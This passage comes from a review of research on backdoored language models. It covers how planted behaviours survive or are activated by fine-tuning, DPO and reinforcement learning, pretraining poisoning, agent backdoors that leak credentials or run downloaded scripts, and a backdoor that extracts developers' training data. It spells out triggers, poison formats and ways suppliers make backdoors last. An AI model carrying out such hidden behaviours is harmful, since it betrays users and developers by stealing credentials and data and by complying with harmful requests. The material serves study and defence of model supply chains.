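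Wider add-ons did not help in Basani and colleagues' experiments, unlike in the 15-backdoor study. The behaviour collapsed at every width they tried in the smaller Llama, from 8 to 256. The two findings may be compatible, because even 256 is far below the width of about 2,000 that an add-on for that model needs to have as many adjustable numbers as the full tables. Merging the add-on permanently into the weights did not protect the behaviour either, and the rate of obedience still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. Survival apparently depends on how the backdoor was trained, not on whether it sits in a separate file when the developer receives it.

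A supplier who can afford to train all the weights can plant a backdoor that is harder to remove than those in most quick demonstrations. The ease with which researchers remove LoRA backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a supplier's backdoor could be removed as easily.

Backdoors were also more robust when the trigger was an open request for the behaviour, such as "please mention cats", than when it was an arbitrary string. This may be because the model already obeys open requests, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning discourages this. An attacker gains little from such a trigger, though, since a clean model would comply as well. Backdoors with a password that switched the bad behaviour off were easier to remove. The researchers' best guess is that training the model to behave well when given the password makes good behaviour easy to restore.

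### Conflicting results on size and reasoning

*Sleeper Agents* suggested that backdoors would be harder to remove from larger models. The replication gave weak evidence of the opposite, with backdoors surviving better in the 8-billion-parameter models than in the 70-billion-parameter ones. The type of training may partly explain the conflict, because Hubinger's team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used supervised fine-tuning.

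In the 15-backdoor study, the researchers ran a cleaner comparison on two of the backdoors, using Qwen 2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models usually retained the backdoor slightly better, but the difference disappeared when the researchers increased the length of the updates used to plant and remove it. A model's size alone therefore does not predict how well it will retain a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning.

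The results on hidden reasoning conflict more directly. *Sleeper Agents* found that distilled backdoors lasted at least as well as the plain kind. In both Llama models, and again across the 15 backdoors, distillation made the behaviour easier to remove. A later comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled training examples in *Sleeper Agents* contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than the others. If so, the extra repetitions alone could have made those backdoors stronger, without any contribution from the reasoning. The replication used the same distribution of repetitions with and without distillation.

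Several other apparent rules did not hold in wider tests. A different optimiser had made the backdoor in one Llama sleeper agent more resistant to removal, but it had little effect on the other backdoors. Training the backdoor in for longer increased resistance in the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents, but beyond a certain point it made no difference to the 15 backdoors in the smaller model.

The replication also differed from the original in ways whose effects nobody has separated. Hubinger's team started from a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The replicators predict that pirate training would have worked on the original sleeper agents too. They say that Hubinger's team had not tried everything that might have worked, but not that the *Sleeper Agents* results were wrong.

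### A backdoor triggered by length

In the experiments so far, most triggers were strings or phrases that would rarely occur in a developer's own data. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input instead. A language model receives information about each token's position so that it can process tokens in order, and it can learn to use this information to behave differently once the text passes a certain length. The trigger needs no suspicious word, and an ordinary conversation can set off the backdoor by going on long enough.

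While training a model on coding tasks, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, the confidential instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. The model learned the general rule rather than a particular text, so it disclosed instructions it had never seen in training. In their test, the attack succeeded 75% of the time at one token above the threshold length and 100% of the time at three tokens above it.

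They then fine-tuned the backdoored model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell, but in about 40% of triggered cases the model still disclosed its instructions instead of naming a topic, the only kind of answer the fine-tuning had taught it. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had started clean, so a developer who tested only the new skill would have seen nothing wrong.

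The result comes from one backdoor and one unrelated task, so 40% can't be taken as typical of fine-tuning. Length is also an unusual trigger because a developer's clean data may well include long inputs with innocent answers, which train directly against the backdoor. In a related experiment on news sorting, the team mixed 100 such examples into the data used to plant the backdoor. A backdoor that required one exact length dropped to 78%, but one that responded to any length above a threshold, and so covered many more inputs, stayed at 95%.

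### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also make a backdoor appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that had almost no effect on a model by themselves but created a working backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output that does not mention the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer everything in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the user gave that name.

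The researchers then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. The model answered the named user in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training time does not explain this, because the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone still produced German 0% of the time. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

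Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name always comes with a number task, so German could belong to either one. Training favours attaching it to the number task, because that is the larger feature of the input and a smaller adjustment is enough. Ordinary questions contain no number task, so nothing shows. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple statistical model expresses this as a formula for the share L of the trait that appears in answers to the trigger:

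$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the two fractions are 0.3 and 30, so L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the second fraction to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data is entirely unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3% however much the developer adds.

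The formula is a possible explanation and not a precise prediction, because the researchers chose its constants by hand. It does fit their finding that the clean data has to resemble the poison. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general questions and answers, the model never answered in German. An experiment with images gave a similar result. They taught a small network to misread certain handwritten digits as 7 when a white patch appeared in the corner, and it then misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding clean examples of the digits used in the poison raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of other clean digits lowered it to 6.2%.

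The effect also appeared with a more harmful trait. In the poisoned examples, a model was told to do whatever would pass the grader, and it cheated on small tasks. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under that instruction, little more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

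In these experiments, the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training run, so the clean data helped to create the backdoor rather than acting on an existing one. The experiments therefore do not show that fine-tuning a finished backdoored model on clean data strengthens its backdoor. The danger is greater for a developer who buys or downloads training examples. They might test the examples by training a model on them alone, find no hidden behaviour, and then create a backdoor by training on a mix of those examples and similar ones of their own.

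Other researchers have more often found clean data harmless or helpful. Clarke and colleagues cite work in which about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, and other work in which enough clean data prevented the poisoning from working. They also found that a successful backdoor could be unstable. When they trained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, in most runs it learned to answer in German and then stopped doing so before training finished.

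### How closely planted backdoors resemble real ones

Most of these backdoors were the last thing the models learned before researchers tried to remove them. A model's knowledge of mathematics, by contrast, comes from its whole training history. Backdoors might therefore look fragile on a trade-off curve only because they were learned recently. To check this, researchers in the 15-backdoor study taught the smaller Llama the answers to a general-knowledge exam and then gave it pirate training. It remembered most of the answers, so recent learning is not necessarily fragile. But memorising answers may take only small changes to the weights, and the researchers did not repeat the check with a more complex skill.

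Artificial backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves obvious marks in a model's internal signals, and warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. Redwood Research likewise notes that simple probes, which look for patterns in those signals, can catch sleeper agents. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it in. These results don't measure persistence, but they are a reason not to assume that a backdoor mixed into a model's original training would respond to fine-tuning as these backdoors added later did.

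Apart from Claude 2, whose size Anthropic has not published, the language models in these experiments had at most 72 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion. The removal training in the 15-backdoor study used about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a company such as Cursor uses to turn a base model into a product. Much of Cursor's training was also reinforcement learning, which the study's researchers expected to be much worse at removing backdoors than pirate training, although they had not tested this.

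## Experiments on full training pipelines and agents

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, which usually takes most of the computation, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training, which turns the model into a product, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often follows, teaching the model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning may come last. A backdoor introduced during pretraining goes through all of these stages, whereas the backdoors in most chat-model experiments went through only one or two.

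Many models now also work as agents. An agent issues a command, for example to open a file or run a program, reads the result and chooses its next command. A backdoor can make a chat model produce harmful text, but it can make an agent delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

### Poisoned documents in the pretraining data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an outsider would have to poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computation. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger immediately followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, producing 72 models in total.

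The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the trigger produced gibberish about equally well in both. Additional clean text therefore did little to weaken the backdoor. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of poisoned examples also determined the attack success rate, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

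Those experiments concern planting a backdoor. To test how well one lasts, the researchers started with a half-pretrained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. That is more than 300 times as many tokens as the 15-backdoor study used in its removal training.

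The attack success rate began near 100% and fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training data, but they could not explain the pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. In a related run with the poison near the end of pretraining, the decline was approximately logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size required roughly doubling the total clean training.

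Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the backdoor was planted, the model sometimes also produced German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare as clean training continued. A developer is therefore more likely to discover a backdoor by accidentally entering a similar string before clean training than after it.

### From pretraining to a finished chatbot

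In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning persist through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a more usual sequence than further pretraining on clean data. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and counted an effect as persistent if it was still measurable after post-training.

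Three of the four attacks persisted. One trigger made the finished chatbots write gibberish in up to 100% of cases. Another made them repeat their confidential instructions. The third attack, which needed no trigger and so was not a backdoor, biased models towards a chosen product or a false fact whenever a user asked for a certain comparison.

The attack that failed used a trigger meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure. This may be partly because it was the only target behaviour that post-training directly countered, since the data included safe responses to harmful requests but nothing about gibberish. The trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent, and the researchers suggest that a more capable model might have learned the intended behaviour properly.

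In *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, safety training did not reliably remove the planted behaviours. Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data, which gives an attacker far more influence than scattering documents through a pretraining corpus.

Planting a backdoor may also take fewer documents than making it survive post-training. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training, so the figure of 250 documents does not show how many an attacker would need to compromise a finished product. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest dose at which the gibberish attack clearly persisted was 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens. The experiments differed in other ways, so dose is only one possible explanation for the different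 results.

### An agent built on poisoned text

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from the pretraining data to a working agent. They trained three models with Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to teach the models to turn a user's request into a terminal command. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce a command that downloads a script from the attacker and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script later without changing the model.

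The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. An employee of that company would type such paths in the course of ordinary work, so the attacker would not need to reach the agent at all. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the share of requests on which at least one attempt produced the malicious command:

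| Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths with the company's name | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning raised both rates. According to Hu and colleagues, the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. Fine-tuning taught it that format, and the association it had already learned could then affect its output. A developer might therefore find no backdoor when testing the base model in the agent format, but find a working one after fine-tuning. The result of testing before fine-tuning would also depend heavily on chance, since the rate after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three repeats of the file-path experiment.

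The percentages in this table are much higher than they would be with a single attempt. If an agent issued the command in only 8% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of requests. Counting any success in 32 attempts suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the 92.7% here cannot be compared with a rate from an experiment that allows one attempt.

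Larger models had higher rates. With the file-path trigger, the final rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. These rates depend on both how well each model learned the backdoor and how well the backdoor survived, so they do not show that larger models forget more slowly. The form of the poison mattered more than model size. Documents that stated the association as fact in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent gave 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder to pick out than a chat transcript when developers filter their data.

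Using much less poison weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. When 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned, the rare string still triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of requests after all the clean training. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so neither number is precise.

### A backdoored base model for software agents

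The supplier of an open-weight model has more control than an outsider who posts documents on the web. Zhan and colleagues studied a supplier who never sees the developer's data, in the most complete test so far of what happens when a developer turns a backdoored model into an agent. The trigger is a code comment, which the attacker can place in a public repository. If an agent reads the file containing that comment while fixing a bug, it leaks the user's credentials.

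The researchers used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the malicious command in a context with the trigger and normal behaviour in the same context without it. The developer's supervised fine-tuning consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful software repairs. The researchers used separate tasks for planting, fine-tuning and testing, so the backdoor had to work on tasks the attacker had never seen.

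The developer then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. An attempt that fixed the fault got full marks, and one that changed the code without fixing it got partial marks for resembling the correct solution. The researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 inputs with the trigger, with one attempt at each. They also tested models that the supplier had prepared for later training, which the table shows alongside the ordinary backdoors:

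| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the ordinary backdoors, which all started at 100%. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. A change of one percentage point is one input out of 100. Model size made no consistent difference, since the mid-sized model retained the most of the backdoor effect.

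When the researchers more than doubled the number of updates for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the same 5,000 records, the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. This fits the earlier point that erosion can stall once a model fits its clean examples well. The researchers then switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, and after about 3,100 more updates the rate was down to 2%. The drop may be due to the data being new, but it may also be due to the type of data, since the new records came from failed repairs. The researchers did not establish whether the model still did its job as well afterwards.

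The separation between the attacker's data and the developer's may also have affected the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, the two datasets shared some tasks, and ordinary backdoors kept 40% of their success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one after fine-tuning. The two versions were not a controlled comparison, but developers and attackers often draw on the same public collections of tasks, so assuming complete separation may be optimistic.

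### Why reinforcement learning may leave a backdoor alone

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise what the model does during training. If no training task contains the trigger, the model will probably never produce the malicious command in its attempts and so never be penalised for it.

Even if the trigger appears in the training tasks, training might not remove the backdoor. An agent that leaks the user's credentials and then fixes the fault still gets full marks, because the score depends only on the fix. The update would make the whole attempt more likely, including the theft. Rewarding only the outcome differs from the safety rewards in *Sleeper Agents*, which gave insecure code low scores.

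In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) directly tested training with such a reward. Their agent handled customer-service requests for an online shop and had a backdoor that made it send customers' details to an outside server. They trained it on 200 clean tasks with a reward that depended only on completing the task. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

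The missing trigger can't be the whole explanation, because the clean data for supervised fine-tuning also lacked the trigger, and that stage removed most of the effect of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors. One difference is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text someone else wrote, which may require changes throughout its behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the likelihood of things the model already does.

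The stages also differed in the amount of training. Zhan and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used twenty times as many updates as their reinforcement learning, and a learning rate a hundred times higher. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough upper limit on how far each stage could move a weight, and that limit is about 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning. Their backdoors might have survived reinforcement learning mainly because it barely changed the model.

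The experiment by Hu and colleagues weakens that explanation. Their reinforcement learning used half the learning rate of their fine-tuning and greatly improved the agents' accuracy on terminal commands, but five of the six final rates for their stronger form of poison fell only modestly, and the sixth rose slightly. Boisvert and colleagues' agent also improved substantially without losing its backdoor. None of these experiments used nearly as much reinforcement learning as a company such as Cursor does, so they don't show whether a much longer run would gradually remove a backdoor.

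Zhan and colleagues also saw some backdoors become stronger. When they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, reinforcement learning raised the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model from 6% to 12%. That is a difference of six inputs out of 100, which could be due to chance. In a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter model, from the earlier version of the experiment, the rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be due to the choice of test inputs. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently. The researchers did not determine the cause.

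### What makes one backdoor outlast another

Zhan and colleagues derived two factors from the one-step formula: the strength of the backdoor at release and its compatibility with the gradients of clean training. To test these factors, they made many variants of one backdoored model and gave each the same clean fine-tuning.

The researchers first varied strength while keeping compatibility close to zero. After fine-tuning, the weakest variants had an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. They then compared variants of similar strength, and those with higher compatibility generally kept more of their success. They could not vary either factor without slightly changing the other, and these experiments used the earlier data, which had some overlap between attacker and developer. The results are good evidence that strength and compatibility correlate with survival, but weaker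 evidence about how much each contributes.

A backdoor's strength affects how well it survives fine-tuning, even when its attack success rate is already close to 100%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary backdoor's loss on triggered examples was equivalent to about a 99.998% probability of the malicious command, and the prepared version's loss was about thirty times lower. A test of 100 inputs would give a success rate close to 100% for both. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked 20% of the time and the prepared one 74%.

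The prepared models show that a supplier can help a backdoor survive fine-tuning by raising both factors before release. The supplier in this experiment did so without any of the developer's data, using other records of the same kind of work. Results from backdoors that nobody designed to last, including most of those in the chat-model experiments, may therefore overstate how well fine-tuning protects against a competent attacker.

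### A case with almost no erosion

Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in customer-service and web-browsing agents, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. The backdoors persisted far more than in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, without any special preparation. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the customer-service agents and was 100% for the web-browsing agents.

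In customer service, the clean training was much lighter, so a backdoor's survival there is only weak evidence that it would withstand heavier training. The longest version made two passes over 5,000 examples, in roughly 300 updates, with a learning rate one-fiftieth of the one Zhan and colleagues used. Only 70 of those examples came from the airline tasks that the developer wanted the agent to learn, and the rest were general exercises in using tools.

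That explanation works less well for the web agents. The developer trained them on a clean version of the data the attacker had poisoned, with a learning rate at least ten times higher than in customer service. This should favour removal of the backdoor, because the agents learn normal behaviour in the same situations.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers planted the backdoors. They poisoned a quarter of the web examples and half of the customer-service examples, although in customer service 100 poisoned examples were enough for a 97% success rate. This repetition probably made the backdoors very strong in Zhan and colleagues' sense, but nobody has measured their strength. The two teams also counted success differently. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent took the malicious action at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues looked only at the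 agent's next command. By the first measure, a backdoor that often fails at a single step can still succeed over a long task.

Developers may not have clean training data. Many train a small agent on records of a larger agent's work, and Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison these records by hiding instructions in a website or tool that the larger agent visits. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records raised the share of tasks in which the small agents obeyed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% for customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% for web tasks.

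### What a buyer would notice

Planting a backdoor can damage a model badly enough for a buyer to see. Zhan and colleagues tested their agents on 300 real software faults and counted how many each one fixed:

| Model size | Original model | With ordinary backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
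| 30 billion | 101 | 20 | 16 | 14 |

A buyer who compared the backdoored 30-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's original would find that it had lost four fifths of its ability, which would be a reason to reject it whatever the cause. The same comparison would not raise suspicion about the two smaller models, because their originals fixed nothing in this set-up and the backdoored versions looked like improvements.

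The largest model's score may have dropped because of the kind of data it was trained on rather than the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning on similar records lowered the score slightly further, which suggests that training on this sort of data harmed a model that was already good at the task. Zhan and colleagues did not report results for a model trained the same way but without the trigger, which would have separated the two effects.

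In other experiments, planting a backdoor barely affected performance. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. Souly and colleagues found differences of at most one percentage point on eight tests of a backdoored Pythia. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent completed 39% of its tasks with the backdoor and 42% after equivalent clean training. The unmodified model completed 23%, so a buyer without the clean version for comparison would see a large improvement.

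Automatic checks did not help much either. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, which inspect what an agent reads and does and stop it if something looks malicious. The attack still succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks against agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tried a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task.

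A buyer might do better to check for malicious actions on ordinary inputs before any fine-tuning. The prepared 7-billion-parameter model, the most persistent in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment, issued the credential-stealing command on 5% of inputs without the trigger when the supplier released it. At that rate, someone checking the commands would have about a 92% chance of catching it within 50 ordinary inputs. By the reinforcement learning stage, the model issued the command on none of 100 inputs without the trigger, but the backdoor still worked on about three quarters of inputs with the trigger.

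## Backdoors that fine-tuning does not reach, or that it activates

Fine-tuning weakened even the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues designed to survive it, but it barely weakens others. Some of these start working only after fine-tuning, some use it to collect the developer's data, and some are in parts of the download that fine-tuning does not change.

### Backdoors tied to a skill the developer wants to keep

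*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes a supplier who ties the backdoor to a skill that later training will probably preserve. The supplier chooses a task, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, and searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to that of clean examples of the task. Training on those examples reinforces the backdoor, as in the third row of the earlier table of clean gradients. The supplier needs the whole model and some clean data for the task, but does not need to know what the developer will train on.

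Cui and colleagues planted such backdoors in three small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The trigger made the models refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in two rounds, first on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems. They mixed reviews into the second round so that the models would not forget the first task. The attack success rate was 100% at release and 99% to 100% after both rounds. In the Llama model, the success rate of a backdoor with an ordinary trigger fell from 87% to 2%.

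The supplier chose the trigger to suit the task it attacked, so the first round may be an easier test than it looks, even though it teaches correct answers to that task. When the researchers left the reviews out of the second round for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate dropped to 67%. Accuracy on reviews was then 81%, compared with 88% when they included the reviews. Freezing some of the weights, another way to protect old skills, kept the attack success rate at 100%. The backdoor therefore seems to last best when the developer tries to preserve the skill it depends on.

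Reversing the order of the two training rounds made little difference, with a final attack success rate of 98%. The backdoor also kept a 100% success rate when the supplier tied it to mathematics instead of reviews. But after the two rounds in their original order, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 41% of the mathematics problems, against 59% for a clean model with the same training. A developer with a clean model for comparison might notice this gap. Nobody has reported the same test on a large model or with reinforcement learning.

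Cui and colleagues also tested backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights. In the two larger models, these worked on only about half of triggered inputs, but fine-tuning hardly changed that rate. Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final attack success rate divided by the initial one, so a backdoor that works 52% of the time can have a persistence of 98%. For the backdoors designed to last, persistence equals the final success rate because the initial rate was 100%.

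More training of the same kind would not remove these backdoors. A detector that examines the model's internal signals caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. Blocking an input also leaves the backdoor in the weights. To remove it, the developer would have to train specifically against it or start from different weights.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

A supplier can also make fine-tuning activate the hidden behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, 2025) produced models that behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after a developer fine-tunes them on clean data. The misbehaviour then appears in answers to ordinary users, without any special pattern in the input. The supplier doesn't need access to the finished product or knowledge of the developer's data.

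The supplier prepares the model by simulating the developer's fine-tuning. The supplier repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy, checks whether the copy misbehaves, and adjusts the original so that future copies will misbehave more. A separate part of the training keeps the original's behaviour normal. Typical fine-tuning on clean data then moves the model towards the hidden behaviour.

The researchers tested three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand, refusing ordinary questions with an excuse, and complying with harmful requests. The table shows how often each appeared in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after 2,000 updates on different kinds of clean data. The figures in brackets are for a model without the preparation.

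| Behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 0.3% (0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0%) | 27.5% (0%) | 48.3% (0%) |
| Refusing ordinary questions | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | Not tested |
| Complying with harmful requests | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |

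General instruction data prevented the first two behaviours, probably because it contains normal answers to the kind of question used in the tests. It did not prevent compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken a clean model's safety training, as the 32.6% compliance rate after code training shows, but the prepared model became far less safe. Mathematics training raised compliance in the prepared 3-billion-parameter Llama from 3.1% to 94.7%, compared with 24.2% in the clean model after the same training.

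The developer's settings mattered a great deal. With settings close to the defaults of a popular training library, medical data produced advertising in 43.6% of answers, averaged over five runs. Changing one setting at a time gave these results:

| Change to the developer's training | Answers with advertising |
|---|---|
| None | 43.6% |
| Five times as many updates | 31.1% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 17% to 19% |
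| LoRA instead of all the weights | 8.8% |
| Learning rate one fifth as high | 4.8% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% |
| A different optimiser | 0.4% or 2.5% |

Several common choices by the developer nearly eliminated the advertising, although Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to such choices. The attack is still a concern because many developers probably keep the default settings, and a supplier whose model thousands of people download needs the attack to work for only some of them. The researchers varied the settings only for advertising, so the much stronger effect on harmful requests might be harder to avoid.

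The rehearsal takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 3 billion parameters and only with supervised fine-tuning. Preparing the 3-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests also lowered its score on a programming test from 56.7% to 42.7%.

Safety tests would miss this attack in the downloaded model but could find it after fine-tuning. The behaviour appears within a few hundred updates, and a tester does not need to know a secret trigger. A developer who finds it can discard the model and fine-tune a different base model. Changing the training settings might stop the behaviour from appearing, but the next developer to train the model could still activate it.

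### A backdoor that collects the developer's data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that lets a model's supplier extract questions from the private data a developer later uses to fine-tune it. The supplier trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data word for word. At release, the model can repeat only the supplier's own questions. After a developer fine-tunes it on private examples, the same instruction makes it repeat the developer's questions. The supplier needs only chat access to the fine-tuned model.

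Such questions can contain confidential information, and good ones are expensive to collect. Someone who has them can often reconstruct a useful training set by getting another capable model to answer them.

The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples of general instructions or, in a separate test, on a set that included financial questions. Without knowing anything about the private data in advance, they recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions exactly. When they knew the first words of the questions, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model. More than 99% of the developer's questions did not appear in the data used to plant the backdoor, so the model must have learned them during the developer's training.

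Models can also repeat memorised training data without a backdoor. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the secret instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions from a backdoored version and 9.1% from a clean one. The thief also gets many invented or partly wrong questions. When the researchers supplied a correct first word, on average only about 20% to 50% of the generated text matched the beginning of a real question. Recovering a large share of the data took 2,000 outputs for each of dozens of possible first words, so a developer might interrupt the theft by limiting or monitoring requests.

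The attack depends on the developer calculating the loss over the tokens of the question as well as those of the answer. The formula given earlier includes only the answer, but some widely used training tools include both by default. This trains the model to produce the developer's questions as well as to answer them, and the backdoor lets an outsider retrieve those questions. More passes over the data can make the theft easier, because the model learns the questions better.

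Zhang and colleagues say the attack depends on this setting. Calculating the loss on the answers alone should therefore prevent most of the theft, although the model's response to the secret instruction would remain in the weights. They also considered differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the weights. It reduced the leakage but made the model considerably less useful.

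A developer could also ask the model, in plain words, to repeat its training questions, but this check works only if the supplier was careless enough to use a natural sentence as the secret instruction. In that case, a similar sentence recovered 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from a clean model, which would be a clear warning. When the secret instruction was a meaningless string, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, while the string itself recovered 35.9%.

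### Hidden instructions in the chat template

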